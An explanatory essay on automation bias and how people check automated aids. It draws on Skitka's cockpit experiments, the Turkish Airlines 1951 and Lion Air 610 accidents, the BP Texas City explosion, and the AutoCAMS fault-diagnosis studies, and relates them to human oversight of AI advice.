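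Comparing the groups on the unannounced events isolates the effect of the aid because both had the same information: the needle entered the same red zone, and neither group received a message. If the event had been hard to see, or the task too dull, the students without the aid would have missed it too. The students with the aid, however, had become used to being told about events. The design can't distinguish between relying on the aid to watch for events and being distracted by an extra panel of messages, but either would be a consequence of having the aid.

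The aid still improved the total score:

| Type of event | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no instruction | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The "about 6" follows by subtraction from Skitka's other averages. The 5.8 somewhat overstates performance, because any button press counted as noticing an unannounced event, while an ordinary event required the right button.

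By these averages, the students' checking improved the score by less than one event in a hundred. Someone who always followed the aid would have scored 88. The students corrected 5.6 of its 12 errors, so *h*, the chance of changing a wrong output, was 0.47. But they failed to carry out 5 of its 88 correct instructions, so *f*, the chance of changing a right one, was 0.06. A student who had consulted the map and gauges every time could in principle have scored 100.

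### What students cannot show about pilots

The students had flown two five-minute practice flights and took part for course credit, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Professional pilots have years of practice scanning instruments and good reasons to care about the result. The students missed 41% of unannounced events, but that figure is not an estimate of how often pilots would miss a fault.

Some of the differences could make pilots look worse than the students. The students' aid failed 12 times in little more than an hour, so they were regularly reminded that it could be wrong. A pilot may fly for years without seeing a particular warning fail. The students also knew which source to believe because they knew their gauges were perfect, whereas in a real cockpit the gauge may be faulty.

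Later research on AI advice gives some reason to distrust results from volunteers with nothing at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their jobs. Several of the studies that did find the bias used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend.

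The pilots who received the fire message don't fit this pattern. They were experts doing something close to their normal work, and almost all of them made the error. Their errors are better evidence than the students' that automation bias occurs in cockpits. But a single dramatic message is limited evidence for an error rate, and pilots might respond quite differently to a less dramatic fault.

### Did they ignore the gauges or never look?

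Someone who follows a wrong message may have looked at the gauges and decided to believe the computer instead, or may never have looked. In the first case they need a better idea of how reliable each source is, and in the second they need something to make them check the gauges.

Skitka tried to separate the two explanations with written scenarios that showed people both sources at once. In one, 70 students imagined that they were flying a twin-engine aircraft when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

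They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. When the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that in the simulator people had not weighed the gauges and dismissed them, but had acted before checking them. Phantom memory fits this account, since a pilot who never looked could later fill the gap with what an engine fire normally looks like. (Experiments in process control, which come later, examine the role of attention more directly.)

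Two further scenarios tested whether people may prefer action, whatever source prompts it. A false fire message calls for action, while normal gauges imply that none is needed. In a story about a car that might be overheating, 69 students tended to favour whichever source indicated that they should stop, even when it was the less reliable one, provided they were in a safe neighbourhood. In a story about a nuclear reactor, 61 students leaned towards shutting it down, and more strongly when a failure to act could release radioactivity. They did so whether the warning came from the computer or the gauges.

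Some of the apparent trust in the computer may therefore be a preference for acting on any warning. The pilots' responses to the fire message don't distinguish the two, because only the computer recommended action. But a preference for action doesn't explain the students' omission errors or every wrong instruction they followed, since the gauges sometimes called for a different action rather than none.

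The scenarios are limited because the students only read text and did not have to fly at the same time. They had time to compare two percentages, and the evidence had already been collected for them. The results suggest that showing the other fire indicators beside the message would help, but only a test on busy pilots could establish how much.

### Is it reasonable to trust the computer?

One objection is that the participants were sensibly saving their attention for other work, rather than showing bias. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh argued in 2000 that people should monitor a system only as often as its reliability warrants, which for airliner equipment would mean hardly at all. Skitka's table also gives the objection some support, since the students with the aid scored five points more than those without it. Pilots must even respond to some cockpit warnings without first looking for confirmation,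 because there is no time to do so when an aircraft is about to hit a mountain.

But how often to monitor a silent aid is a different question from whether to check a message before acting on it. Suppose that a check costs *c*, counting any delay, that a share *p* of the messages is wrong, and that acting on a wrong message costs *L*. If the check reliably exposes a wrong message, it is worthwhile when

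*c* < *p* × *L*

The students' aid gave 94 instructions, of which six were wrong, so *p* was about 0.06. At that rate, a glance at the gauge is worth the effort if the harm from a wrong response outweighs the effort of about 16 glances. The gauges were on the same screen and the students knew they were accurate, but even a glance may not have been worth the effort to a student who only wanted the course credit. An unnecessary engine shutdown is far more serious than a student's wrong response, and the pilots could check the other fire indicators without leaving their seats.

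As with the baggage alarms, an aid that is rarely wrong overall can still give messages that are often false. If a warning system reports every fire, but real fires and false fire messages each occur on one flight in a million, half of its fire messages are false.

The objection is more convincing for omission errors. To catch an event that the aid has missed, an operator has to keep looking at the gauges without any sign that something is wrong, and each look takes attention away from steering. With a wrong instruction, the operator at least knows when to check. If the students had been weighing effort against benefit sensibly, they should have caught more of the wrong instructions than of the unannounced events. Instead, they caught 35% of the wrong instructions and 59% of the unannounced events. A preference for action may explain some of this difference, but the result is hard to explain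 as a sensible way to save effort. The pilots also said that the message alone did not justify a shutdown, which counts against the objection.

### Making people check

After the first experiment, Skitka tested several remedies by giving 144 students a similar task with six unannounced events and six wrong instructions. Some students worked alone and others in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction from the aid. In training, one group learned that they could check the instructions against the map and gauges, and another learned that they had to. A third group also had to check, but first heard an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

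Only this explanation had a clear effect. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among those who had only learned that they could check. Students who were ordered to check but not given the explanation followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. The word "Verify" made no difference, perhaps because it appeared beside both correct and wrong instructions and so didn't help the students judge when to be suspicious.

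None of the remedies reduced omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events across all conditions. The training helped only with wrong instructions, perhaps because each instruction reminded the students of it. The best-trained group still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Skitka counted only these two kinds of error, so the experiment does not show whether the trained students also rejected more correct instructions.

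More surprisingly, two-person crews did no better than individuals. If each student missed 31% of the unannounced events, and two students missed them independently, both would miss an event only about 10% of the time. As with the camera and the inspector at the pin factory, a second check adds little when both checks fail on the same items. Two people who share an aid may both wait for it to alert them, and people often put in less effort when they share responsibility.

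Skitka's pairs did not closely resemble an airline crew, though. Only the student acting as pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot had to solve 75 multiplication problems as well as watch the screen. A company that wants a real second check could give the second person a different source of evidence and require them to report what it shows before anyone acts, but the experiment did not test this.

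Accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's actions, has worked better against other biases. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports experiments with students and with commercial pilots. In both groups, participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check that it was working correctly, and they made fewer errors.

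In the 1998 study, imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did better, whatever the experimenters had told them, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. If so, feeling accountable was a sign of careful checking rather than its cause. The study therefore doesn't show that airlines should hold pilots more strictly to account, though one null result doesn't prove that accountability never helps. The effect probably depends on what pilots have to answer for. They have a reason to look at other indicators if they must say which ones confirmed a fire, but a reason to follow the computer's advice if they must explain every departure from it.

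### From warnings to advice

The warning systems in this research contained no AI, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes the same limit in the aviation evidence. According to its summary of later work, automation bias also appears when people make decisions with AI, including medical diagnoses, but its size and persistence vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. The 65% from Skitka's students therefore poorly predicts the rate for any particular AI system.

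Pilots would also find an AI system's recommendations harder to check than a fire message. They can check a fire message against another indicator, but no single gauge shows that a recommended route is bad, so they have to think of alternatives and compare them. In 1994 Layton, Smith and McCoy found that when a flight-planning tool suggested a route early on, pilots leaned towards it even if the tool had overlooked something important and the route was poor.

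In 2015, Dorneich and colleagues tested whether it helps pilots when the system explains its recommendation. Under high workload, airline pilots tended to take the top-ranked plan even though information was missing and a better plan was available. When the information behind a recommendation was poor, an explanation increased the pilots' trust in the system but did not improve their decisions.

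## Two airliner accidents that began with one faulty sensor

In two accidents involving Boeing 737s, near Amsterdam in 2009 and off Jakarta in 2018, a faulty sensor sent a false value to software that controlled the engines or the tail. The pilots who received the false fire warning had a message to check, but these pilots received no message about the software's error and had to work it out from how the aircraft behaved.

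Neither aircraft used AI. In both accidents, the software correctly followed fixed rules that engineers had written. The accidents are still relevant to AI oversight because software turned a raw signal into a decision and acted on it, while the manufacturer relied on people to step in if the signal was wrong. The flight recorders also allow a second-by-second comparison of what the crews could see and what they did.

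### Amsterdam: a height of minus eight feet

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951 from Istanbul crashed in a field 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Schiphol airport, killing nine of the 135 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) starts its reconstruction with the radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing the echo of a radio signal.

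The aircraft had two radio altimeters, one for each pilot's display. The autothrottle, which sets the engines' thrust, used the height from the left one and would switch to the right one only if the left system marked its own reading as unusable. During the approach, the left system gave a height of −8 feet. That height was impossible in flight, but it was within the range the system was designed to report, so the system marked the reading as valid.

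Just before a normal touchdown, the autothrottle enters a mode called "retard flare", which pulls the thrust levers back to idle and holds them there. The mode engages when the height is below 27 feet, the flaps are well extended, the autothrottle is controlling speed, and the aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor moving to one. The false height met the first condition while the aircraft was still at 2,000 feet. When the crew selected a descent, the aircraft met the rest, and the engines went to idle. The right autopilot, which had the correct height from the right altimeter, kept the aircraft on the glide path, the sloping radio beam that leads down to the runway. With the engines at idle, it could do this only by steadily raising the nose, and the aircraft lost speed.

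| Time | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09 | 2,000 | 175 | The aircraft lines up with the runway, above the glide path |
| By 10:24:23 | 2,000 | 168 | The crew selects a descent, the engines go to idle and "RETARD" appears on both displays |
| 10:24:36 | | | The safety pilot mentions a radio altimeter failure, and the captain confirms it |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 | 169 | The aircraft reaches the glide path |
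| 10:25:10 | 900 | 158 | The crew extends the flaps fully, then selects a landing speed of 144 knots |
| 10:25:23 | 750 | 144 | The speed falls below the selected value |
| About 10:25:38 | | 126 | The frame around the speed reading turns amber and flashes |
| 10:25:47 | 460 | 107 | The control columns shake to warn of a stall |
| 10:25:56 | 350 | | The thrust levers reach full power |
| 10:26:02 | | | The recording ends |

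In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. Within a second of the warning, someone, probably the first officer, pushed the thrust levers about halfway forward. The captain then took control, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the levers back to idle. One of the pilots disconnected it, but the levers did not reach full power until nine seconds after the warning had begun. By then the aircraft had stalled at 400 to 450 feet, and recovering from a stall takes 500 to 800 feet of altitude. Simulator tests indicated that full thrust immediately after the warning would have saved the flight.

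### What the crew could have noticed

The right altimeter was working and the first officer's display showed its reading, so a glance at both displays at 2,000 feet would have exposed the fault. But the crew already knew that something was wrong with a radio altimeter. False landing-gear warnings had sounded during the descent, the captain had remarked "radio altimeter", and the safety pilot mentioned the failure 71 seconds before the stall warning.

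The crew did not know which systems used the false height. Boeing's pilot manuals did not explain that the autothrottle relied on the left altimeter even when the right autopilot was flying the aircraft. *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009), a study for the Board, argues that the crew could have believed the right autopilot protected them from the fault. Dekker writes that the autothrottle always uses the left altimeter, but the Board found that it would have switched altimeters if the left system had flagged a failure. To have epistemic access, in the sense of Sterz and colleagues, an operator has to know both that a sensor is wrong and which decisions depend on it.

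The speed reading, the angle of the nose and the position of the thrust levers gave the pilots evidence of the result that did not depend on either altimeter. The speed was too low for 24 seconds before the stall warning. When the captain called out "500 feet", he could have read a speed of about 125 knots, 19 below the selected value, at the same eye level on the same display.

All three pilots missed it, partly because the fault at first had the effect they wanted. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway so close in that it met the glide path from above. It had to descend and slow down at the same time, which requires idle thrust. For more than a minute, the aircraft behaved normally. Dekker points out that the crew then had to notice that the aircraft had not stopped slowing down and that the autothrottle had not changed mode. People find it hard to notice when something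 fails to happen, especially when the system has so far done what they expected.

The displays did not help much. "RETARD" can also refer to a descent mode, after which the autothrottle normally returns to protecting the speed, and the display did not distinguish the two modes. The speed appeared on a moving strip of numbers, which takes longer to read than a needle on a round dial.

During those last 24 seconds, the captain and first officer were also working through the landing checklist, which was late because of the steep approach. The first officer was on his 17th training flight with passengers, and the captain was both instructing him and supervising the flight. The safety pilot was meant to point out anything the other two missed, but the captain had just asked him to warn the cabin crew about the landing. Like the pairs in Skitka's experiment, the crew gained little from having an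 extra person.

### What earlier flights had recorded

The Board found 148 false radio heights in ten months of data from the aircraft's previous 1,143 flights. Pilots had reported only a few of them. Some of the false heights were above 2,500 feet, where the displays do not show radio height, so nobody could have seen them.

The flight data recorder held only the accident flight and the nine before it. On two of those nine, the autothrottle had also entered the retard flare mode. Both crews landed, and neither entered the fault in the aircraft's technical log, because they could not reproduce it on the ground or it did not recur on the return flight.

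Between January 2008 and February 2009, technicians recorded 16 actions on this aircraft's altimeters, such as replacing antennas and exchanging computers. The altimeter computer's self-test often found nothing wrong, and the left computer passed it even after the crash. The Board never established why the height reading had jumped to −8 feet.

Boeing had known of the effect on the autothrottle for years. In 2004, its safety review board discussed two approaches on which negative height readings had triggered the retard flare mode, one at 2,100 feet and the other at 1,200. After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing concluded that this was not a safety problem and left the fault in place, partly because it expected pilots to have enough warnings to step in.

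The statistics behind such judgements were weak. Boeing estimated that this generation of 737s had 456 cases of a false height without a failure warning in 2008, but it received only two reports of the retard flare mode that year. The usual failure rate is also the number of failures divided by total flying time, even though the autothrottle can enter this mode by mistake only during the approach. If the approach takes 10 minutes of a three-hour flight, counting all three hours makes the rate 18 times smaller than the rate during the approach. The Board suggested dividing by the time exposed to the hazard instead.

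### Jakarta: a sensor 21 degrees out

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea shortly after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had a sensor on each side of its nose to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wings. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the two sensors' readings differed by about 21 degrees from the take-off run until the recording ended.

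The faulty left sensor fed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing had added to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when its nose is high. If the angle of attack is too large while a pilot flies by hand with the flaps up, MCAS trims the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It used one sensor at a time without comparing the two. The summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) calls MCAS "undisclosed", because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals.

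The crew could see something was wrong as soon as they took off. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and messages reported that the left and right displays disagreed about speed and altitude. Half a minute into the flight, the captain's display showed 340 feet and the first officer's showed 570. No message mentioned the angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing had designed an alert to appear if the two sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for 10 seconds. But in the software Boeing delivered, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not bought.

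The alert might not have been enough. It would have identified the faulty measurement, but pilots who had never heard of MCAS could not have inferred from it why the nose kept dropping. The pilots near Amsterdam were in much the same position, since they knew about the altimeter fault but not which systems depended on the altimeter.

KNKT's timeline shows the automatic trim running for 10 seconds when the flaps first came up. The crew soon extended them again, which kept MCAS off, though they had no way of knowing this. They later retracted the flaps again, and MCAS started in the same second that the flaps were fully up. It activated 21 times over the next five minutes or so, for one to seven seconds each time. The crew, mostly the captain, brought the nose back up every time with the trim switch on the control column. MCAS usually started again about five seconds after the pilot released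 the switch.

Meanwhile, the first officer was trying to find a checklist. The captain had first asked him to carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed about a minute after take-off. The first officer found the written checklist three minutes and 40 seconds later, but it was for a different problem. He also had to answer an air traffic controller, who changed the flight's heading eight times.

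The captain then asked the first officer to take over the controls. Over the next 47 seconds, MCAS trimmed the nose down for a total of 23 seconds, and the first officer trimmed it up for 10. The trim setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3, where a lower number means more nose-down. He was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force (42 kilograms) as the aircraft descended at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

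### The same fault the day before

The previous evening, another crew had flown the same aircraft from Denpasar, on Bali, to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. Their control column also shook from take-off onwards, and the aircraft kept trimming its nose down after each correction. They landed safely after about an hour and a half.

The captain had handed the controls to the first officer and was free to investigate. He compared the two main displays with a separate standby instrument and concluded that the left one was wrong. After several rounds of automatic trimming, the first officer said that the column was becoming too heavy to hold. The captain then used the cut-out switches to disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. The problem returned when he switched the motor back on, so he disconnected it again, and the crew trimmed by hand with a wheel for the rest of the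 flight. They reached this solution within a few minutes of take-off and had help from an off-duty pilot travelling in the cockpit.

This crew knew no more about MCAS than the crew of flight 610 did, but they did not need to, because the cut-out switches stop any automatic trimming, whatever its cause. The standby instrument gave them independent evidence about the displays, and switching the motor back on was a simple test that confirmed the source of the trouble.

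It would be unfair to fault the second crew for not doing the same. Boeing expected pilots to recognise MCAS's faulty trimming as a "runaway stabiliser" and use the cut-out switches. Pilots who train for that fault expect the motor to keep running, but MCAS stopped whenever the pilot trimmed and then waited before starting again. One success with three pilots in the cockpit is also weak evidence of how often two would succeed.

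KNKT found that the successful crew's defect entry after the flight was incomplete. The captain had reported the disagreeing speed and altitude readings, but not the shaking column or the use of the cut-out switches. Technicians did not fix the fault, and the crew of flight 610 took over the aircraft without knowing that anyone had used those switches, or why.

### Comparing sensors and limiting the software

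In both accidents, comparing the aircraft's two sensors would have revealed the fault before the software acted. From 2006, new 737s had autothrottle software that allowed the retard flare mode only if the two radio heights were within 20 feet of each other. On flight 1951 they were almost 2,000 feet apart. But the software was incompatible with about 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, and no aviation authority had made it mandatory. The Board's tests also showed that it did not always prevent the mode from activating when it shouldn't.

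After the Lion Air accident, Boeing changed MCAS so that it would turn on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agreed.

Two sensors can show that one of them is wrong, but not which one. A third would let the software go with the majority. With only two, the safest response is usually to stop the automatic action and tell the crew, if the aircraft can fly without that action. The 737 MAX can fly without MCAS, and a pilot can set the thrust by hand.

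Comparison fails if both sensors go wrong in the same way. Turkish Airlines suspected that moisture was corroding the altimeters' antennas, and all four antennas sit in a line under the same fuselage. A fault in the spare sensor can also cause the comparison to switch off a function whose own sensor is working. At the time, a rule against using the autothrottle with a faulty altimeter applied only to faults found before departure. When the Board asked Boeing to consider extending the rule to the whole flight, Boeing raised a similar objection, that this would needlessly take away working systems.

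A disagreement alert leaves the decision to the crew, so it has to lead them to the right action. The crew of flight 610 had two such alerts, about speed and altitude, but neither was obviously connected with the altered trim. An alert about a dangerous result may work better than one about its cause. After the Amsterdam accident, the Board asked Boeing and the aviation authorities to assess an audible low-speed warning. Such a warning would help pilots notice low speed whatever the cause, even if they were not looking at the speed display.

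Boeing also limited what MCAS can do if both the sensor comparison and the crew's diagnosis fail. It now activates only once in response to a false angle reading, and never by more than the pilot can counteract by pulling on the control column. The captain of flight 610 gained only about five seconds each time he corrected the trim, but under the new design one correction would have been enough.

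Both aircraft already had cut-out controls. The pilots of flight 1951 could have disconnected the autothrottle with a button, but whoever pushed the levers forward after the stall warning did not disconnect it first, and the autothrottle undid the correction within about a second. A cut-out works only if the operator realises that an automatic system is countering their inputs and has a usable alternative once it is off. Trimming a 737 with the hand wheel is slow, and the wheel becomes harder to turn at high speed. After the Lion Air accident, Boeing said it was updating its manuals and training as well as the software.

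In 2009, by contrast, Boeing first responded by advising crews to monitor their instruments carefully. Dekker criticised such advice as contrary to decades of automation research, and noted that a single failure could still lead to the same result.

### Crew error and design error

The Dutch Safety Board blamed both the crew and the design. It found that the pilots could not have known what the faulty altimeter would do to the autothrottle, but that they failed to monitor the speed and carried out the stall recovery incorrectly. It also found that they should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet, as Turkish Airlines required if the aircraft was not ready to land by that height. The flaps were not fully extended, the engines were idling, the speed was too high and the checklist was unfinished.

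Dekker was more sympathetic to the crew than the Board was. He found no persuasive evidence that they had rushed the approach or that their teamwork had broken down, whereas the Board held that their communication did not follow the airline's procedures. The captain had almost 11,000 hours on the Boeing 737. Dekker argued that if this much experience was not enough to catch the fault, few other airlines could feel safe.

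The Board's point about the 1,000-foot rule is strong, because following the rule would have saved the flight without anyone having to understand the autothrottle. But crews often break it. The Board cites Flight Safety Foundation research showing that many landings follow approaches that do not meet such criteria, and that pilots tend to judge for themselves whether an approach can continue. Enforcing the rule would reduce the risk from many kinds of fault, but for this one, comparing the altimeters is more dependable because it does not rely on every crew making the right decision under pressure.

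KNKT also found several causes. Karmini and Mason (2019) summarise them in *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* as a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. They report that the crash happened partly because nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly when the automated system malfunctioned.

How investigators divide the blame is open to dispute. According to Wikipedia's *Turkish Airlines Flight 1951*, the New York Times claimed in 2020 that the Dutch investigators had left out or played down criticism of Boeing after pressure from the company and US safety officials. The published report does criticise Boeing for failing to recognise the danger and warn pilots.

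### Catches that nobody investigates

Investigations begin after a check has failed, so their reports can show in detail how a person missed an error, but not how often people catch one. On the aircraft that crashed near Amsterdam, the false height triggered the retard flare mode on three of the last ten flights, and two of the three crews landed safely. Nobody other than those two crews would have known about the earlier faults if the aircraft had not later crashed.

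Two catches out of three do not give a usable estimate of *h*, the chance that a check changes a wrong outcome. Three cases are too few, and the two earlier crews may have had an easier task. For example, idle engines would look wrong much sooner on an approach that meets the glide path from below. Investigators examined the recorder only because the third crew failed, so the sample was certain to include at least one failure.

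Some of the sensor faults that pilots catch are never recorded, so someone who reads only accident reports may conclude that pilots hardly ever notice a faulty sensor, and a manufacturer that counts only pilots' reports may conclude that the sensor hardly ever fails. Accident reports also include few false alarms by the crew, such as a pilot disconnecting an automatic system that was working properly, because those cases seldom end in a crash.

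Even when investigators examine a flight, the recorders don't show what the crew were thinking. Dekker stresses that data about what a crew did can never fully explain why they did it. None of the three pilots of flight 1951 commented on the word "RETARD", and all three died, so nobody could ask whether they had read it and taken it for the normal descent mode or had never looked at it.

Routine flight data can fill part of the gap, because the equipment records every flight, including those on which the crew noticed or reported nothing. The Board found the 148 false heights in these data. Turkish Airlines had the data before the crash but did not use them as a main source for maintenance. After the crash, its maintenance company began to check the data from every flight for a set list of faults.

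## Process plants: a false level reading and tests of a fault-finding aid

An operator in a refinery control room may sit hundreds of feet from the equipment and know it almost entirely through instruments, whereas airline pilots can feel their aircraft move and compare several displays. At BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005, an instrument on one tower showed a slowly falling liquid level for three hours while the tower filled to the top. Flammable liquid overflowed and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

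The instruments at Texas City did not use AI, and the operator had a wrong reading with few ways to check it. Psychologists in Berlin later studied how people check an automated aid that diagnoses faults in a simulated plant. Many participants accepted a wrong diagnosis even though they had every reading they needed to check it.

### A falling reading in a filling tower

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated the accident for two years. Its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes the tower as a 170-foot column that separates a hydrocarbon mixture into a light and a heavy part. Operators were restarting it after a month of maintenance. Feed entered near the middle, and heavy product was supposed to leave at the bottom through a valve that controlled the level.

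A transmitter measured the liquid level only within a five-foot span in the bottom nine feet of the tower, and gave it as a percentage of that span. The startup procedure called for 50%, or about 6.5 feet above the bottom of the tower. The night shift filled the tower until the transmitter read 99%. Operators often overfilled it during startups because the level tended to swing, and too low a level could damage the furnace that heated the liquid.

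The day operator resumed the startup at 9:51 a.m. with the outlet valve closed, because he understood that he was not to send heavy product to storage. CSB found that he and his colleagues had probably misunderstood each other about which storage tanks were full. It later calculated how high the liquid had really been:

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading (feet) | Actual level (feet) |
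|---|---|---|---|
| End of the night filling | 99% | 8.95 | 13.3 |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 | 67 |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 | 98 |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8.0 | 140 |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 | 158 |

The likely cause of the false reading was that technicians had calibrated the transmitter for the wrong liquid density, because BP had not kept the instrument's data sheet up to date. Many level instruments in effect weigh the liquid between a lower and an upper connection to the tower. Once the liquid covers the upper connection, adding more no longer changes the reading, which then depends only on density:

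reading ≈ 100% × (actual density / density assumed in the calibration)

Liquids become less dense as they heat up. If the transmitter followed this simplified formula, the fall in its reading from 97% to 79% between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m. would mean that the liquid's density dropped by about 19%. The reading would then have reflected the temperature of the liquid at the bottom of the tower, not the amount of liquid in the tower.

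The reading did not look suspicious, because 88% is a plausible value, unlike the altimeter's −8 feet near Amsterdam, and the day operator expected the level to fall as the tower heated up. He told investigators he believed the startup was safe as long as the reading stayed within the transmitter's range.

### The sight glass and the silent alarms

The tower had a sight glass, a window through which a worker outside could have checked the liquid level independently, but dark residue had made it unreadable for several years. The day operator knew this and did not ask anyone to look. Without a readable glass, technicians also could not calibrate the transmitter properly. Operators had reported problems with both the glass and the transmitter before the startup, but supervisors postponed the transmitter's repair until afterwards because they thought there was too little time.

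Two alarms were supposed to warn of a high level. The first used the transmitter's own signal and sounded at 72%. It went off at 3:09 a.m. and stayed active throughout the startup, which was not unusual. Over the last 19 startups, operators had run the tower for more than 50 hours with that alarm active.

The second alarm was independent of the transmitter and had its own switch, which should have tripped at 7.9 feet, or about 78%. Worn and misaligned parts had jammed the switch, so the alarm never sounded. The day operator took the silence as confirmation that the level had fallen.

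The transmitter read 97% while an alarm set for about 78% stayed silent, so at least one of them had to be wrong. But the operators did not know the alarm's setting, which was not in the procedure, the training materials or the control system. Operators can draw a conclusion from a silent alarm only if they know at what level it should sound and have some reason to think it works.

Another silent alarm misled the day operator at 1:14 p.m., when liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower. The pressure jumped, and relief valves released the liquid into a drum with an open stack. The operator noticed that the drum's high-level alarm had not sounded and concluded that trapped gas had raised the pressure. The alarm's float was damaged, but technicians had often tested the alarm by pushing the float with a rod, which hid the damage. This test shows that the switch works when the float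 moves, but not that liquid will move the float. The threat images that software inserts at airports have a similar limitation.

The procedure required a full check of the alarms before the startup. Technicians had begun the check the day before, but a supervisor told them to stop because there was no time. He then initialled the procedure to confirm that they had completed the check.

### What the flow readings could have revealed

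The operator had one more source of evidence. Flow meters measured how much liquid entered and left the tower, and they did not depend on the level transmitter. The comparison of the two flows is called a material balance:

rise in level per hour = (flow in − flow out) / volume per foot of tower

At 10:10 a.m., feed was entering at 20,000 barrels a day. The outflow meter showed 4,100 barrels a day, although CSB concluded that probably nothing was leaving. The 170-foot tower had a capacity of about 154,800 gallons, or roughly 910 gallons per foot. Even after subtracting the false outflow, the remaining 15,900 barrels a day is about 27,800 gallons an hour, enough to raise the level by 30 feet an hour and cross the transmitter's entire five-foot span in ten minutes. With no outflow, the level would rise 38 feet an hour, which agrees well with CSB's level of 67 feet at 11:16.

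A rough calculation would therefore have exposed the error more than two hours before the explosion, even with one faulty flow meter. The operator also knew he had shut the outlet valve. But the control system showed the inflow and the outflow on different screens and did not calculate the balance. The startup procedure neither told the operator to calculate it nor explained how.

He also had a harmless explanation for a falling level. The night shift's log entry was so brief that he thought they had filled only the tower, when they had also filled the pipes and heat exchangers. He could therefore suppose that liquid was moving from the tower into empty equipment. Each hour of comparing the flows would have made this harder to believe.

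He had little time for such comparisons. He was running three process units, which BP estimated took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift under normal conditions, and he also had to manage the startup. He had worked 29 days in a row and was sleeping five or six hours a night. The supervisor who knew the unit left at 10:47 because of a family emergency, and nobody with comparable experience replaced him.

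At 12:41 p.m., the pressure rose and the crew blamed overheating, which had raised it in earlier startups. The day operator became concerned that no heavy product was leaving the tower, and he began to open the outlet valve a minute later. Product started to flow at 12:59. Opening the valve was the correct response, but by then it was too late. It also made the liquid in the tower expand faster, because the hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed.

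A display that compares the flows would have been a modest change, and regulators had already recommended it. After explosions at a Texaco plant in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, the UK's Health and Safety Executive advised plants to give operators an overview of the whole process and, where appropriate, a summary of the material balance. With such a display, the operator doesn't have to do the arithmetic. A plant could also connect an alarm to it, although the alarm would have to be tested separately.

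BP's computer records also showed that the liquid had risen above the transmitter's range in 15 of the last 19 startups, including the final one, and stayed there for over an hour in eight. Managers had access to these records but did not review them effectively. As with the false radio heights on the Turkish Airlines aircraft, the problem had occurred often enough without serious consequences to seem normal to operators.

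### A simulated plant that records what people open

Accident investigators can establish which readings were available, but to learn which ones people looked at, they usually have to rely on those people's memories. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message showed how unreliable such memories are. The Berlin psychologists avoided this problem by hiding each reading until a participant clicked on it.

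The AutoCAMS simulation imitates the life-support system of a space capsule. The system normally keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits automatically. When a fault occurs, such as a blocked valve or a defective sensor, a warning light comes on and an aid displays a diagnosis. Participants can accept the diagnosis and order the matching repair, or first check it by opening tank readings, flow-meter readings and history graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. They also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, so checking the aid takes time away from other tasks.

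Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, measured checking as

share checked = necessary readings opened before ordering a repair / all readings necessary to verify the diagnosis

Participants need two readings to verify the diagnosis of a simple fault, and three or four for a harder one. For the most complex diagnoses, they also have to operate the controls and watch the effect, and these steps count towards the share. Someone who opens two of four necessary readings scores 50%, however many irrelevant ones they open.

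Their first experiment involved 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid. The second group's aid only diagnosed the fault, the third's also listed the right actions, and the fourth's carried out those actions once the student agreed. All the students practised for a day. The researchers told those with an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis.

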